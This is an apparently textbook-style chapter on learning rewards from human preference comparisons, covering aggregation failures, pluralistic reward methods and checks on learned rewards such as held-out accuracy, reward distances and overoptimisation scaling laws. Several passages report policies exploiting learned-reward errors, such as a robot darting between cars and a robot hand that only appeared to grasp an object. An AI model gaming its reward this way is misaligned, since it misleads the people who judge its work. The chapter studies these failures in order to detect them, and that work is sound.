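Suppose ten residents compare three routes for the delivery robot. Eight slightly prefer the pavement route. The other two use wheelchairs, and the robot blocks their way on that route.

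| Route | Value to each of the eight | Value to each of the two | Average value | Share of comparisons won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 10 | −20 | 4.0 | 80% | 0.97 |
| Road | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 50% | 0 |
| Detour | 8 | 10 | 8.4 | 20% | −0.97 |

The pavement route has the lowest average value and the highest fitted reward. If the two wheelchair users valued it at 8 instead of −20, they would still rank it last, so their answers would not change, but its average value would be 9.6, the highest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, because of cases like this, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

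The example assumes that everyone always picks the route she values more. With Bradley-Terry noise, the strength of a preference affects the answers, but the logistic curve flattens out, so a wheelchair user who prefers the road by 29 would answer almost exactly like one who prefers it by 5.

In effect, each resident contributes an option's position in her own ranking instead of its value to her. One advantage is that a few people with extreme preferences can't decide everything. And if hidden context only adds noise with the same distribution to every option, the fit usually still ranks options by their average value. But the method can also be harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from mostly well-off students to leave out a grant for low-income students. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but low-income students may not find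 out how to pay for college.

People can also benefit from lying about their preferences when routes are ranked by Borda score. Suppose six residents rank the routes pavement, road, detour, and four rank them road, pavement, detour. The pavement wins 80 percent of its comparisons and the road wins 70 percent. If the four claim to like the pavement least, its share falls to 60 percent and their favorite, the road, comes first.

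According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. The fit then follows Copeland's rule instead of Borda's, and a 51 percent majority counts the same as a 99 percent majority.

### Mixed labels in language-model data

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for these effects in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons between chatbot responses. People chose the more helpful response in one part of the data and the more harmless one in the other. When a reward model is trained on both parts, its input does not include which criterion each person used.

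The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful response. They measured how often a model gave the harmful response a higher reward than a safe one, and how often it picked the more helpful response to harmless prompts.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
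| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show their remedy, distributional preference learning. For each response, the model outputs a probability for each of several possible rewards. The predicted chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a reward drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. A response that is helpful but harmful tends to get a wide distribution. Judging responses by the bottom 1 percent of the distribution penalises that width. With this rule, the model preferred harmful responses about half as often as the ordinary model did.

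The distributions can also reveal hidden context that nobody recorded. In the version used in the table, the response explained 63 percent of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 53 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 41 percent for the two combined.

### A lower reward for the option everyone prefers

If each option has its own reward, an option that everybody prefers to another always gets the higher reward. But a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features of the response. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that calculating rewards this way can violate two basic requirements of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one. Pareto optimality requires the reward to agree with every unanimous preference.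 Pairwise majority consistency requires it to match the majority's preference on every pair whenever some available reward function can.

To see how a unanimous preference can lose, suppose the town chooses among four timetables for its robots. Eight residents want more deliveries and value an extra centimetre of distance from pedestrians as much as two deliveries. The other two residents care only about having fewer deliveries. Everyone compares all six pairs of timetables, and the reward is a weighted sum of deliveries and distance.

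| Timetable | Deliveries per hour | Distance from pedestrians (cm) | Value to each of the eight | Value to each of the two | Fitted reward relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 100 | 230 | −30 | 1.70 |
| B | 20 | 100 | 220 | −20 | 1.11 |
| C | 10 | 50 | 110 | −10 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 51 | 111 | −9 | −0.05 |

All ten residents prefer D to C, but the fit gives C the higher reward. It assigns a weight of 0.058 to each delivery and only 0.011 to each centimetre.

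To rank D above C, the reward would have to give more weight to a centimetre than to a delivery. The gap between B and C, which differ by 10 deliveries and 50 centimetres, would then be more than six times the gap between A and B, which differ by 10 deliveries. But residents split 80 to 20 on both pairs, and the model can only match those splits if the two gaps are about equal. Ranking C above D lowers the likelihood very little, because the two timetables are so similar. This ranking also violates majority consistency, since the eight residents' own weights would produce the majority's order A, B, D, C.

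Ge and colleagues' proof uses six options and covers a wide class of convex losses as well as Bradley-Terry. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that one of its parameter vectors is wrong, but a different choice repairs the proof. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) find the same failure with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters. They restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards in an idealised case where the differences between compared options all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, though majority consistency can still fail there.

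Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule that satisfies both requirements. It considers only linear rewards that respect every unanimous preference. From the options that at least one of these rewards can rank first, it picks the one with the most majority wins. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on. For the timetables, it returns the ranking A, B, D, C. The rule assumes that a linear reward can express each person's ranking, and it requires the majority's choice on every pair.

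Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about individual rankings. They allow each option's reward to deviate from the linear formula and look for the smallest total deviation that satisfies the axioms. These deviations aren't available for new responses, so a second version also penalises mistakes in the linear part. On a dataset with individual labels, this version violated the axioms 16 percent less often than a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

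It is unclear how much these failures matter in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that large groups are rarely unanimous, but they consider the axiom more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then do worse than another on every principle and still get a higher reward.

### Learning more than one reward

A distribution over rewards shows that people disagree but not who disagrees with whom. The other remedies keep some of that information, and they differ in the data they require about the people who answered.

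| What the method learns | What it needs to know about who answered |
|---|---|
| A distribution of rewards for each option | Nothing |
| One reward per group | Which answers came from the same person, and how many groups there are |
| A varied set of rewards or policies | Nothing during training, but a few answers from a known group to choose one for it |
| Shared components with personal weights | Who gave each answer, and some answers from every new user |

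Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain in *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* why a separate distribution of values for each option can be insufficient. Suppose a robot can visit places A, B and C. One group values them at 1, 1 and 0, and an equally large group values them at 0, 0 and 1. Every place then has the same distribution, an even chance of 1 or 0. Visiting A and B gives one group 2 and the other nothing, while visiting B and C gives each group 1, but this difference does not appear in the distributions.

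#### One reward per group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first sorts people into groups. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each person to the model that best explains her answers. It then refits each model to the answers of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, it trains a single policy, at each step improving it for whichever group is currently worst off.

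A language model simulated the people in the main experiments. With two groups of equal size, an ordinary reward model predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72 percent of the majority's choices and 42 percent of the minority's, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

The sorting algorithm placed all 60 training users in the right group within four rounds. On one dataset, the resulting policy beat the original language model in 57.5 percent of comparisons judged by one group's standards and 60 percent by the other's. A policy trained on a single reward scored 56 and 52 percent with balanced data, and 55 and 45 percent with data skewed ten to one. The balanced result is the fairer comparison because the sorting experiment used groups of equal size, and the second group's gain over it is still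 substantial, at 8 percentage points.

#### A varied set of policies

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues treat every comparison as a separate objective, which a policy or reward function meets if it ranks the pair correctly. They prove that, if answers contain no noise, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal on these objectives. Their method looks for such policies by repeated selection:

1. Start with many random candidates and put the comparisons in random order.
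2. Keep only the candidates that get the first comparison right, then those that also get the second right, and so on. If no remaining candidate gets a comparison right, skip it.
3. When one candidate is left, or the comparisons run out, add a survivor to the next generation.
4. Reshuffle and repeat until the new generation is full, then change its members slightly at random and start again.

When answers contradict each other, whichever comes first in the shuffle takes priority, so they do not cancel out. In a simulated room with two doors, where each group wanted the robot to use a different door, the method found a policy for each. A competing method that trained many policies on the pooled answers found a policy for only one door. On the HH-RLHF data, the average of the learned rewards preferred harmful responses to jailbreaks in 17.6 percent of cases, and their 10th percentile did so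 in 15.0 percent. This is better than an ordinary reward model but slightly worse than the low end of the distribution learned by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

The theorem assumes noiseless answers, which is a serious limitation because a careless answer also counts as an objective and sometimes comes first in the shuffle.

#### Personal rewards from shared components

Personal reward models combine component rewards, such as rewards for brevity or formality, that are the same for everyone, using weights that differ from person to person. The system learns the components from people's answers during training, so people don't have to name their criteria, a point *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) emphasises. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *LoRe* (2025) use the same structure. For a new user, the system keeps the components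 fixed and learns only the weights, which should need only a few answers. A 2026 variant, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, also estimates how uncertain each person's weights are.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, cast doubt on how much the personal weights add. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part, then tested how much the personal part contributed on two large datasets of real preferences. On one of them, Community Alignment, removing the personal part changed accuracy on unseen comparisons by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users with five answers each, learning personal weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The shared part alone was 3 points more accurate than the reward model they started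 from.

They also checked that their method could find personal preferences by testing it on artificial users with preferences built in. A user's own reward predicted her choices about 40 points better than another user's did. The real data may contain weaker preferences, or preferences that the features of the one language model they used do not capture. Even so, a developer should compare a personal reward model with a shared one before claiming that it serves individuals.

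Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the published code for *LoRe*. The code formatted rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and preferred responses as plain text, so the model could tell them apart by punctuation alone. It reached about 98 percent accuracy. After the correction, accuracy fell to about 59 percent, no better than the original reward model.

### Choosing one policy for everyone

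Even with a perfect reward function for each person, somebody still has to choose a policy from the Pareto front. Suppose the ten residents can choose among three robot services, and the table shows each person's gain over having no robots.

| Service | Gain for each of the eight | Gain for each of the two | Total | Smallest gain | Product of all ten gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **82** | 1 | 100 million |
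| Y | 8 | 4 | 72 | 4 | **268 million** |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 50 | **5** | 10 million |

The argument for using the total, or a weighted version of it, is Harsanyi's theorem applied to residents instead of objectives. If each resident's preferences satisfy the lottery conditions, any rule other than a weighted total must either break one of those conditions or favour one option when every resident is indifferent. Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by considering someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten residents. That person would choose X, because it has the highest expected gain. The theorem does not determine the weights, and enough small gains can outweigh any harm to a few people.

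That last point is the best reason to put the worst-off first, as Chakraborty and colleagues do. The two residents cannot opt out of a service that uses their pavements, and they have little reason to accept X just because it is convenient for their neighbours. But the rule ignores how much everyone else loses. Choosing Z over Y leaves eight people worse off by 3 each to make two people better off by 1 each.

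John Nash's bargaining solution offers a compromise. It maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement, and here it selects Y. Halpern and colleagues illustrate how it rewards broad approval by comparing a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but the first response has the larger product.

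The product has another advantage when the rewards come from comparisons. The scale of a fitted reward depends on how consistent the answers are, so different people's gains may be in different units. If one resident's gains were all ten times as large, the option with the highest total would change from X to Y, and the option with the largest minimum gain would change from Z to X. Y would still have the highest product, because every product would grow by the same factor. Bargaining also requires knowing what happens without an agreement, which comparisons between services do not reveal unless "no robots" is one of the options.

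Ordinary datasets may not contain enough information to apply any of these rules. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each person answers only once, a population in which everyone is indifferent can give the same answers as one split evenly between two strongly opposed camps. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the population's distribution of preferences, and a developer can then apply any of the rules.

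They also report how much average value can be lost. Here utilities lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how sharply people's answers respond to differences in utility. When η is large, the option with the highest pooled reward can have an average value lower than the best option's by a factor of roughly η or more. With one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a factor better than about η/2, and the unbeaten mixtures used for cyclic preferences achieve that factor.

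Separate models avoid the need to weigh people's interests against each other when one person's policy does not affect anyone else. The student who needs a grant can hear about it while the others skip it. This is a strong argument for personal chatbots if the data support personal rewards. It does not apply to robots on a shared pavement, or to a chatbot user who wants help harming somebody else.

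## Testing a learned reward

All of these methods, whether for one person or several, produce a reward function that nobody wrote by hand. It can match the answers well and still lead a robot to do something that none of the answers covered. An engineer can run four checks before relying on it, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

| Check | What it needs | What a failure looks like |
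|---|---|---|
| Predict held-out comparisons | Answers left out of the fit | Accuracy far below people's own consistency, or implausibly far above it |
| Measure the distance to another reward function | A known true reward, or a second fit | A large distance that harmless differences do not explain |
| Optimise the reward a little | A simulator, or many responses to choose from | The learned reward keeps rising while an independent measure falls |
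| Compare the trained policy's own runs | New answers from people | People prefer the old policy and the learned reward prefers the new one |

### Held-out comparisons

The engineer counts how often the learned reward ranks held-out pairs as the designer did. These pairs should come from runs that weren't used for fitting, since clips of the same run look alike. If the designer picks the better of two segments 80 percent of the time, no reward function can be expected to match more than 80 percent of her answers on that pair. A much higher score is a bad sign. For example, a punctuation error in the code for *LoRe* produced an accuracy of about 98 percent. If the reward does badly even on the answers used to fit it, its form may be too simple. A large residual from the search for the closest Markov reward can also suggest this.

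A learned reward can genuinely score high on held-out pairs and still contain a dangerous error. Suppose darting between parked cars makes up 0.1 percent of the robot's recorded steps, and the learned reward wrongly ranks it above everything else. If the engineer draws two steps at random, the chance that at least one is a dart is 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2 percent. The learned reward can therefore rank 99.8 percent of pairs correctly, but a robot that fully optimises it will dart every time it can. A thousand held-out pairs would include about two pairs with a dart, too few to stand out among ordinary mistakes.

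In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that if the training data cover every combination of state and action, a low enough average error in the learned reward over those data guarantees a nearly optimal policy. They measure error as a share of the true reward's range. How low the average must be depends on how rare the rarest combination is. If the average error is ε, a combination that makes up a share *m* of the data can have an error as large as ε/*m*. For the darts, an average error of 0.1 percent allows an error as large as the entire range.

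They also prove that if the states and actions a bad policy visits make up less than ε of the data, some reward function with an average error below ε makes that policy optimal. This reward function gives the highest possible reward to everything the bad policy does and matches the true reward everywhere else. Large tasks easily meet the condition. For example, among more than 100 bad policies, no two of which share a state-action pair, at least one must visit pairs that make up less than 1 percent of the data. The theorem is a worst-case result because it shows that such a reward function exists, but not that a learner will find it.

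Limited training also offers some protection. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simple kind of policy that wrong rewards for some outputs hardly matter if the starting policy almost never produces those outputs. However, their starting probability must be below a limit that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. A robot that darts once in a thousand steps before training may be safe after a short training run but dangerous after a long one.

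### Accuracy and the trained policy

Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but training also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal rewards to the outputs the policy usually produces. Suppose a policy produces two outputs equally often. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 rank them the same way as rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, but the variance is 0.0001 instead of 0.16. The minimum training time in the proof scales with the variance to the power −1/3, so it is about 12 times as long for the closer rewards. Rescaling all the rewards does not always help, because the large gaps may be mainly between outputs that the policy rarely produces. The same reward model can therefore suit one language model and not another.

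Some errors in a learned reward even help training. In an example from Shang and colleagues, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to produce the mediocre output, training first concentrates on it and then stalls. If the reward function wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the policy learns to produce the best output without first concentrating on the mediocre one.

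They also trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. This remained true when they stopped counting errors on outputs that scored below the policy's average, although the correlation usually improved.

Most benchmarks for reward models are shared sets of held-out comparisons, and a higher score on them does not always mean better results after training. RewardBench, for example, uses pairs of responses on chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

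For RewardBench 2, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent instead of 50. The best model scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. *Skill-RM* (2026) still lists 84.1 as the highest overall score among the conventional reward models it compares. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predicted results well when a reward model was used only to pick the best of several responses. When it is used to train a policy, results can be much worse if the two come from different model families, even if the reward model scores well.

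Newer benchmarks cover narrower uses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model follows one user's criteria. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with how well they picked responses and at 0.37 with their results in training, compared with at most 0.14 for two alternatives. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports, which have no reference answer. These scores can rule out a poor reward model but are a weak basis for choosing among good ones.

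### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Two reward functions can look very different and still lead to the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what comparisons cannot determine about a reward function, even with unlimited data.

Perfectly consistent answers determine only the order of the options, not the scale of the reward. Answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model also determine the scale. Rescaling the reward never changes which policy is best for that reward alone, but it can change which policy is best once the engineer adds another objective or a penalty.

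**Added constants.** Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the total rewards of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing them cannot reveal the constant. As in Weng's conversion, the constant can change the best policy only if runs can differ in length. An engineer who has compared only clips of equal length should therefore set the constant separately, for instance by comparing runs of different lengths.

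**Potential shaping** gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward of each step. Over a run, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. For example, the robot walks from its depot to a corner and then to a customer's door, where the run ends. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the door, and γ = 0.9. The corner has a potential of 5, and the other places have a potential of 0.

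| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to corner | 0 | 4.5 |
| Corner to door | 10 | 5 |
| Corner back to depot | 0 | −5 |

The direct route returns 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the true reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the shaped one. If the robot goes back once before delivering, both returns are 7.29. The robot therefore gains nothing by walking back and forth, whereas it might with a simple bonus for moving toward the address. If all starting states have the same potential, the two rewards cannot be distinguished by comparing whole runs, but they can by comparing single steps, since the last step earns 10 points more than the first under the true reward and only 0.5 more under the shaped one.

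Shaping and scale leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. The reward for steps that were impossible in the old environment can matter in a new one. If a locked gate kept the robot off a staircase during training, the answers contain no information about the stairs, and the network's reward for them is only an extrapolation. If the gate is open in the new environment, that extrapolated reward may determine the robot's route.

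### Distances between reward functions

Subtracting one reward function from another is a misleading way to compare them. The true and shaped rewards in the table favour the same policies even though they differ by 4.5 or 5 points on every step, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for a delivery differ by only 0.02 but favour opposite policies. A useful distance has to remove the differences that don't affect which policies a reward favours before it compares the two functions.

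EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), replaces the reward R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for going from *s* to *s*′ with

R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ × (average reward for leaving *s*′) − (average reward for leaving *s*) − γ × (average reward overall).

Any potentials cancel in this expression. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards, which ignores scale, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The averages use next states drawn independently of the current state, so they include transitions that the robot could never make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this tests a learned reward far outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. Its distance, DARD, uses the environment's transitions instead.

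*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One version starts from a fixed policy and replaces each action's reward with its advantage, the expected gain from taking that action first instead of following the policy from the start. It then divides each list of advantages by its length as a vector to remove the scale. Suppose that at the corner, the policy sends the robot on to the door or back to the depot with equal probability. The value of being at the corner is then 8.4 under the true reward and 3.4 under the shaped one. Going on has an advantage of 10 − 8.4 = 1.6 under the true reward and 5 − 3.4 = 1.6 under the shaped one. Going back has an advantage of −1.6 under both, so the distance is 0.

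A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. If one policy is replaced with another that the learned reward rates at least as highly, the loss in true value, as a share of the gap in true value between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such replacement, the loss is also at least a smaller constant times the distance, so a large distance always reflects a possible loss. EPIC gives no such guarantee, because its bound grows with the size of the rewards, even if large rewards cancel out over every run.

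On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random tasks, the EPIC and DARD distances each had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual loss, and the comparable STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86. Estimates from samples are less reliable. For a simulated arm, on a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, which should have scored 0, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. The order was correct, so such estimates can rank learned rewards, but a single value is hard to interpret. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the scale and puts unrelated rewards at about 0.5. However, half the distance between two perpendicular vectors of length 1 is 0.71, which is closer to the random reward's 0.69 on the halved scale.

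STARC assigns two rewards a distance of zero if every action has the same average reward under both in the current environment. Suppose crossing a square leads to a dry side or a flooded side equally often. A reward of 4 for the dry side and 0 for the flooded side is then equivalent to a reward of 2 for each. If a week of rain makes the flooded side more likely, the first reward averages less than 2 and the two are no longer equivalent. The engineer should therefore recompute the distance with the new environment's transitions.

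All these distances require a second reward function to compare with the learned one. In a simulation, the engineer can generate answers from a known reward and test whether the method recovers it. With real people, the only option may be to fit the reward twice, on separate halves of the answers. If the distance between the two fits is large, the answers have not determined the reward, but the fits may also be close only because they share a mistake.

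### Optimising a little

The next check is to train a small policy on the learned reward and judge the policy by a measure other than that reward. Katkuri and colleagues compared a robot arm's success rate under such a policy with its success rate under an "oracle" policy trained on the true reward. With their best setting, the learned-reward policy matched the oracle at opening a drawer. If an oracle also fails, the problem is probably the training algorithm rather than the learned reward.

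Over-optimisation occurs when further increases in the learned reward lower the true one. To measure it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* responses and the one the proxy scores highest is kept.

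The gold reward first rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. With constants α and β that depend on the proxy and the method, the fitted curves were

- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling;
- *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-*n*, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train directly on comparisons follow the same curve as reinforcement learning, so omitting a separate reward model does not avoid overoptimization.

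Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data. Suppose the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a share *p* of responses is relevant to any one prompt, and the KL divergence may not exceed K. After M comparisons, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2*p*M))).

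The logarithm appears because the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above average, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. With *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ and the useful budget K from 7.1 to 13.3. A budget smaller than K wastes data, while a larger one leaves more room to exploit the proxy's errors without raising the ceiling.

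Tests of the law used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gain, log M explained 99.0 percent, and the square root of M explained only 80.3 percent. The returns to more data clearly diminish fast, although the results for the smallest proxy barely distinguish the first two formulas. The tests covered best-of-*n* and an idealised reweighting of responses. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more divergence for the same gain, so an engineer cannot simply apply the same budget to it.

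### What a penalty for leaving the starting policy buys

With the usual penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, the best policy for a single choice weights each action's starting probability by exp(reward/β), as in direct preference optimisation. Suppose the robot's starting policy darts between cars 0.1 percent of the time, and the learned reward for darting is 1 point higher than for every other action. The robot then darts 0.7 percent of the time with β = 0.5, 13 percent with β = 0.2, and 96 percent with β = 0.1. A strong enough penalty can keep darting rare, but it holds back an equally rare good action just as much.

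In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty on divergence worked like stopping training early. It did not increase the gold reward reached at a given divergence, though this may depend on the training settings. Fluri and colleagues prove that a learned reward with low average error can still lead to a bad policy under this kind of regularisation.

How well the penalty works also depends on how often the learned reward makes extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if very large errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution), weakening the penalty can make the true value arbitrarily high. If such errors are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies earn an arbitrarily high learned reward with no gain in true value.

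For example, suppose a response has a starting probability of one in a billion and a mistaken reward of 10,000. A policy that produces this response 1 percent of the time, and otherwise responds as before, raises the average learned reward by 100 with a divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.15. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to be light-tailed, but future ones may not be.

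### Asking about the trained policy

A trained policy produces runs that the original comparisons never covered, so the last check is to ask people about those runs. Suppose the learned reward predicts that the new policy will win 90 percent of comparisons with the old one, but people choose it in only 55 of 100. The standard error is 5 points, so chance does not explain the gap. The engineer can add these answers to the data and fit the reward again, as in the usual training loop, but then needs new answers for the next test.

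This check catches errors that only appear after optimisation, but not people's mistakes about what they see. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object would have passed if people had judged it from the same camera angle. A second camera or a sensor in the hand would have shown that it wasn't holding the object.

### Tests for vector rewards

A vector reward can pass all these checks and still have the wrong objectives. If a multiobjective Bradley-Terry fit has swapped or rotated the objectives, neither testing it on held-out answers of the same kind nor training a policy with equal weights can detect the error.

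The engineer should therefore compare the entire learned front with the true one, in both directions. The guarantees of Drago and colleagues cover only the policies on the learned front, which may be missing some policies from the true front. Suppose a delivery policy called Reckless makes 10.2 punctual deliveries and 0 bump-free trips, while Fast makes 10 punctual deliveries and 1 bump-free trip. An owner who gives punctuality 90 percent of the weight prefers Reckless, by 9.18 to 9.10. If the learner has found only half the true conflict, putting all the weight on its punctuality objective is equivalent to putting 75 percent on true punctuality. That selects Fast, so no setting produces Reckless. In a simulation with known objectives, the engineer can find such gaps by checking that every policy on the true front has a close match on the learned one.

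To test the labels, the engineer can train one policy on the learned "safety" reward alone and another on the "punctuality" reward alone, then ask people which is safer and which is more punctual. The engineer can also test the rewards directly with edited recordings. If two recordings are identical except for a bump in one, the one with the bump should get a lower safety reward and the same punctuality reward. If its punctuality reward is also lower, an owner who turns up "punctuality" will unintentionally make the robot more cautious.
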